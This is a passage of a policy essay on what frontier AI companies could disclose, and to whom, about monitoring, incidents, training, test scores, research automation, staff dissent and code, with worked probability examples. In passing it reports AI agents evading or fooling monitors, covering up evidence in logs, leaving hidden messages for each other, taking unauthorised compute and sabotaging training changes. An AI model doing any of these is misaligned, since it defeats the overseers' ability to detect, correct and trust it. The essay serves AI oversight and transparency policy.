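These questions were chosen partly because answering them would put little burden on companies, and regulators may already be entitled to some of the answers. That makes them good questions to start with, but not necessarily the most informative. A company could truthfully list five safeguards that all work badly. Its answer to another of the 15 questions, about how it has tested its safeguards, would reveal this.

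A company could send each disclosure to the public, a government, outside researchers or an intermediary such as METR, which would read the evidence and publish its conclusions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send details of training and architecture only to governments. They would also send risk assessments, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards to independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own.

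This division is sometimes hard to apply because, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, a better alignment technique can both serve as a safeguard and improve what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues would publish a general summary of most subjects and send the details to regulators and trusted assessors.

### Monitoring and incidents

Figures on monitoring help outsiders judge whether a company would notice if its agents misbehaved, and interpret the number of incidents it reports. Suppose one company monitors 20% of its agents' activity, catches half of the incidents in that part and reports five. It has probably had about 50. A rival that reports 20, four times as many, has probably had only about 25 if it monitors everything and catches 80% of incidents.

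What the monitors read also matters. In the three-week exercise at Anthropic, the METR researcher acted in place of an AI model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable the monitors. That conclusion is reassuring only if the monitors read the models' reasoning and the models write down their plans.

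A company could publish the share of its agents' actions that monitors check, the share of the agents' reasoning that monitors read, and the share of staged violations that monitors catch. An outside assessor could test the catch rate by staging 100 violations. If the monitors caught 90, the true rate for violations of that kind would probably be between 83% and 94%. Real violations might be harder to catch, especially if an agent could alter the logs. In October 2026 METR advised companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence.

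Rivals would gain almost nothing from these percentages. But a description of how the monitors work could help an attacker or a model evade them, so only regulators and assessors should receive it. In their IAPS guide to risk reporting, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues advise companies redacting a report to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read it.

Incident reports show what models have already done. They are more useful if they include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, had more than 2,000 reports by 2024, but Kolt and colleagues note that it covered only tangible harm from AI systems already in use. If an internal agent took computing power it was not supposed to have and staff stopped it in time, the event would not appear there. Delaney and colleagues want companies to set a low threshold for reporting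 observed misbehaviour, which would cover such a case.

A low threshold for reporting incidents could produce more reports than anyone can read, since Anthropic's monitoring already flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. A company could instead publish the number of incidents of each type and describe only the worst. If an agent has entered someone else's system, the victim's records are the best check on what the company reports. If there is no victim, an assessor could read a random sample of transcripts and see whether the company counted the misbehaviour in them.

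Regulators and victims should hear about a serious incident immediately, while the public can wait for technical details until someone has fixed the flaw. Other developers need the details too, because their own agents may behave the same way. If OpenAI had warned them in May 2026 about the hidden message boards, they could have searched their training runs for similar boards. Under Kolt and colleagues' rule of reciprocity, companies that share nothing would not receive such a warning, even though they may need it most, so the rule makes more sense for routine reports than for urgent warnings.

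### How the company trained the model

Disclosing how a model was trained helps outsiders decide how far to trust its written reasoning and its behaviour in tests. *Total research transparency would be nice* notes that many companies have said they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on chains of thought. This is too vague to check. A company could instead publish the share of training episodes in which a grader saw the model's reasoning, when in training this happened, and whether seeing it changed the scores.

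The company should give the same figures for any earlier model whose output it used as training data. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which models passed on behavioural traits through hidden signals in the data they produced. A fault could therefore reach a new model even if the company made no mistakes in training it.

The question about human review concerns deliberate sabotage by an AI system. If AI agents make 1,000 changes to the training process in a month and experts review 90% of them, 100 take effect without review. Outsiders would also need to know how the company chooses those 100, because an agent that can predict the choice could hide a harmful change among them. Charnock and colleagues think these figures may belong in private reports to regulators, since they could expose gaps in oversight.

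An assessor inside the company can check its account of training against the training records, but an assessor without access to them has to rely on the company's word. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. A checklist makes lying riskier, but it cannot catch an honest mistake, such as Anthropic's first answer to METR about pressure on chains of thought.

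Rivals would learn little from a lab's error rates and much more from a full description of its training. But readers need part of that description, such as the total amount of training, to interpret the errors. An intermediary could review the total in confidence and publish its opinion of how much an error mattered.

### Scores and research automation

Scores show what a company's best model can do, and a series of dated scores shows how quickly its models are improving. Each score should come with the dates when the model finished training and was tested, a description of the harness, and the score at which the company would consider the model dangerous. Without this information, readers may not know what to conclude. Transformer quotes someone who independently analyzed OpenAI's tests for biological risk, could not tell whether o1-preview met the company's definition of "high risk", and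 doubted that OpenAI could tell.

Early scores are more useful to outsiders the longer a company keeps a model to itself. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it, and that METR had access to GPT-5 for only three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's staff may have had it longer. Outsiders can soon test a model themselves if it is released within weeks, but if it is never released, the published scores may be the only measurements they get. *Model access for third parties* says that in late June 2026 the public could not buy access to the most powerful internal models at any price.

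The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that people learn much more by using a model than by reading test results. That is probably right, but a company can publish scores without giving anyone access to the model, and an assessor can check the scores by rerunning the tests, which requires knowing exactly how the company ran them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* mentions STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their tests are rigorous, which so far covers only chemical and biological weapons.

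The assessor also needs a version of the model without its usual restrictions. According to a comment on *Model access for third parties*, Apollo Research could use Claude Fable only with strict filters on AI research, whereas OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without them. An assessor who tested only a filtered model might greatly underestimate how much the unfiltered version helps the company's own researchers.

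Charnock and colleagues recommend RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two public tests of research and programming skills, but warn that the best models may be approaching the maximum scores. Once models reach those scores, the tests can no longer measure progress. Companies would need to introduce harder tests before then and run both the old and new tests for a while, so that readers could connect the old scores to the new ones.

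Figures on research automation help outsiders judge how soon today's evidence will be out of date. Delaney and colleagues suggest several that would be easier to check than a company's own estimate of how much work AI "leads". For instance, a company could compare its spending on running models for AI research with its researchers' salaries, and a financial auditor could confirm both amounts from the accounts. This comparison would show how heavily the company relied on AI, but not how much AI sped up its research. To measure the speedup, the company could give similar research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI.

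If a company surveys its staff instead, the guide suggests recording how long they take to answer each question. A two-second answer to a difficult question is probably worth little.

None of these figures would reveal a method to rivals, but some might alarm them. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies might race if they noticed a competitor suddenly moving computing power into internal AI research. They propose publishing only general or adjusted figures and giving exact amounts to regulators or to assessors bound by confidentiality agreements.

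### Staff who disagree

Employees may know that an official report leaves something out. A company could publish how many of its safety staff disagree with the report's conclusions and summarize their reasons, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. Rivals would gain almost nothing if the summary left out technical details.

Disagreement is hard to measure fairly. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about research automation encouraged reassuring answers. Staff who own shares or fear for their jobs may also say less than they think. Private interviews with an outside assessor would avoid some of this, but the assessor might miss the people who know about a problem. If five of a company's 100 safety employees know about a serious problem, one random interview has a 5% chance of reaching one of them, and ten interviews have only about a 42% chance of reaching at least one.

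A confidential channel works better because any of the five could use it. Most complaints should go to assessors, regulators and the company's board, who can investigate before anyone publishes an accusation. An assessor who hears that "three employees think the risk is higher" can ask them why, while the public can do little with that statement.

### Code and small copies of models

Publishing code and algorithms could reveal a danger that nobody had thought to ask about, but it would also give rivals the most help. The AI Futures Project guesses that about two thirds of new methods would reach covert projects if companies published their research. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company had run the code it published unless they could compare that code with training records.

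Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a compromise in which large companies would have to release small "analog" models, trained similarly to their largest models and distilled from them. Anyone could then look for faults in the small models, while the companies kept the large ones private. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that safety methods developed on small models also work on larger ones.

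Studying a smaller copy of a large model helps researchers improve their methods, but it is weaker evidence about the large model itself. The copy might be too weak to attempt the deception that makes the original dangerous. A company could also train the copy more carefully and so avoid the original's faults. An assessor with access to both sets of training records could check for this. Outside access to the code should be limited to assessors who read it inside the company, at least while rivals and covert projects would benefit from it.

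### A ranking and the judgements behind it

An item of information deserves a high rank if it could change an outsider's view of the danger, if someone can check it, and if it gives rivals little. On that basis, a reasonable order would be:

| Rank | Information | Question it helps answer | Value to rivals | What the public should get | What only regulators or assessors should get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
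| 1 | Monitoring of agents | Would the company notice misbehaviour? | Very low | Share monitored and share of staged violations caught | How the monitors work |
| 2 | Incidents and near misses | What have the models already done? | Low | Counts, and accounts of the worst cases | Full records |
| 3 | Account of training | Can anyone trust the model's reasoning and its behaviour in tests? | Low for errors, high for methods | Errors and their extent | Training records |
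| 4 | Dated scores of the best internal model | What can it do, and how fast is progress? | Low | Scores, dates and danger levels | Access to repeat the tests |
| 5 | Research automation | How soon will the evidence be out of date? | Moderate | General figures | Exact spending and computing data |
| 6 | Staff dissent | Does the official account leave something out? | Very low | Number of dissenters and their reasons | Private interviews |
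| 7 | Code and algorithms | Is there a danger nobody has asked about? | Very high | Perhaps a small copy of the model | Code, read inside the company |

Disclosures about monitoring rank above incident reports because a company that does not look for incidents can honestly report none. Test scores rank above figures on research automation mainly because an assessor can repeat a test in days, while METR needed eleven weeks to study automation at Anthropic. Staff dissent ranks low as a public disclosure, but it may be an assessor's best source of leads.

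This order rests on the judgement that the most urgent danger is agents misbehaving inside the companies. The incidents of 2026 support that judgement, but someone who fears that one company will get far ahead of the others would put research automation and scores first. Someone who thinks covert projects would gain little from published methods would rank code higher.

The order also assumes that monitors can still catch most misbehaviour, which may stop being true. Delaney and colleagues' three risk factors are the ability, motive and opportunity to cause harm. They expect safety arguments about ability to weaken as models improve, and arguments about motive to become the most important in the long run. Monitoring provides evidence about opportunity. If models become able to evade it, outsiders will depend more on knowing how companies shaped the models' motives, so the account of training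 should then come first.

### How much a clean report is worth

The value of any item also depends on who decides what goes into the report. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 companies have a serious hidden problem. A sound company gets a clean report 95% of the time, and a company with a problem still gets one 60% of the time, perhaps because it answers its own questionnaire. Sound companies then receive 855 clean reports, and companies with a problem receive 60. A clean report should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a problem only from 10% to about 6.6% (60 out of 915).

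If an assessor who can read the company's records gives a clean report to only 20% of the companies with a problem, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to about 2.3% (20 out of 875). Readers would need three or four separate reports of the weaker kind to learn as much, provided the reports did not all repeat the same mistakes.

The company can undo this improvement if it controls publication. Suppose it removes half of the assessor's bad findings, and readers cannot tell:

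| Source of the report | Companies with a problem that get a clean report | Chance of a problem after a clean report | Chance of a problem after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker process | 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| Better-placed assessor | 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| Better-placed assessor, but the company secretly removes half of the bad findings | 60% | 6.4% | 64% |

Secret removal therefore cancels almost all the information that the assessor's better access added to a clean report. If the company removed every bad finding, every report would be clean and the chance would stay at 10%. Letting the assessor tell readers that something was removed would restore much of that information, though companies also redact for innocent reasons.

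Letting a company withdraw unnoticed has a similar effect. Suppose half of all companies never agree to an assessment, and those that get a bad result can leave without anyone knowing they took part. A bad report from the better-placed assessor would have raised readers' estimate of the chance of a problem to 64%. Without the report, readers can't tell a company that withdrew from one that declined at the start, so their estimate rises only to about 16%.

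METR allowed what it called a "silent exit" in its 2026 pilot. Its *Frontier Risk Report* also says that METR set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the four companies might have refused to take part without these concessions. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public receive.

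### The case against any ranking

Every item in the ranking addresses a danger somebody has already imagined. Before 2026, few people writing such a list would have asked whether agents in separate tests could leave messages for one another, yet that ability made the attack on Hugging Face possible. Cotra faced the same limit in METR's pilot, where she had to connect each question to a known risk.

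A hypothetical calculation shows how serious this limit is. Suppose a list covers 70% of the serious problems a company might have, and an assessor who follows it finds 95% of those. If the chance of a serious problem is again 10% before the assessment, a clean report lowers it to about 3.8%. If the assessor found every problem on the list, a clean report would still leave a chance of about 3.4%. If the list instead covered 90% of possible problems and the assessor still found 95% of those, the chance would fall to about 1.7%. Once an assessor already finds most of the problems on a list, expanding the list helps more than checking it more thoroughly.

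A ranking could also lead companies to concentrate on the figures at the top and neglect whatever nobody asks them to report. Charnock and colleagues admit that companies could treat a list like theirs, which was meant as a minimum, as the most they need to do.

This is a strong argument against relying only on a list, but even under total research transparency, people would have to decide which of an enormous number of records to read first. A regulator can also require the highest-ranked items from every company and still give assessors time to investigate whatever looks strange. Delaney and colleagues usefully add that a company should explain why it has left out any evidence on the list. In its report on GPT-5, METR explained that the model's limited ability to act on its own made some tests for sabotage unnecessary. Readers could then dispute that reason, which they could not have done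 if the tests had been left out without explanation.
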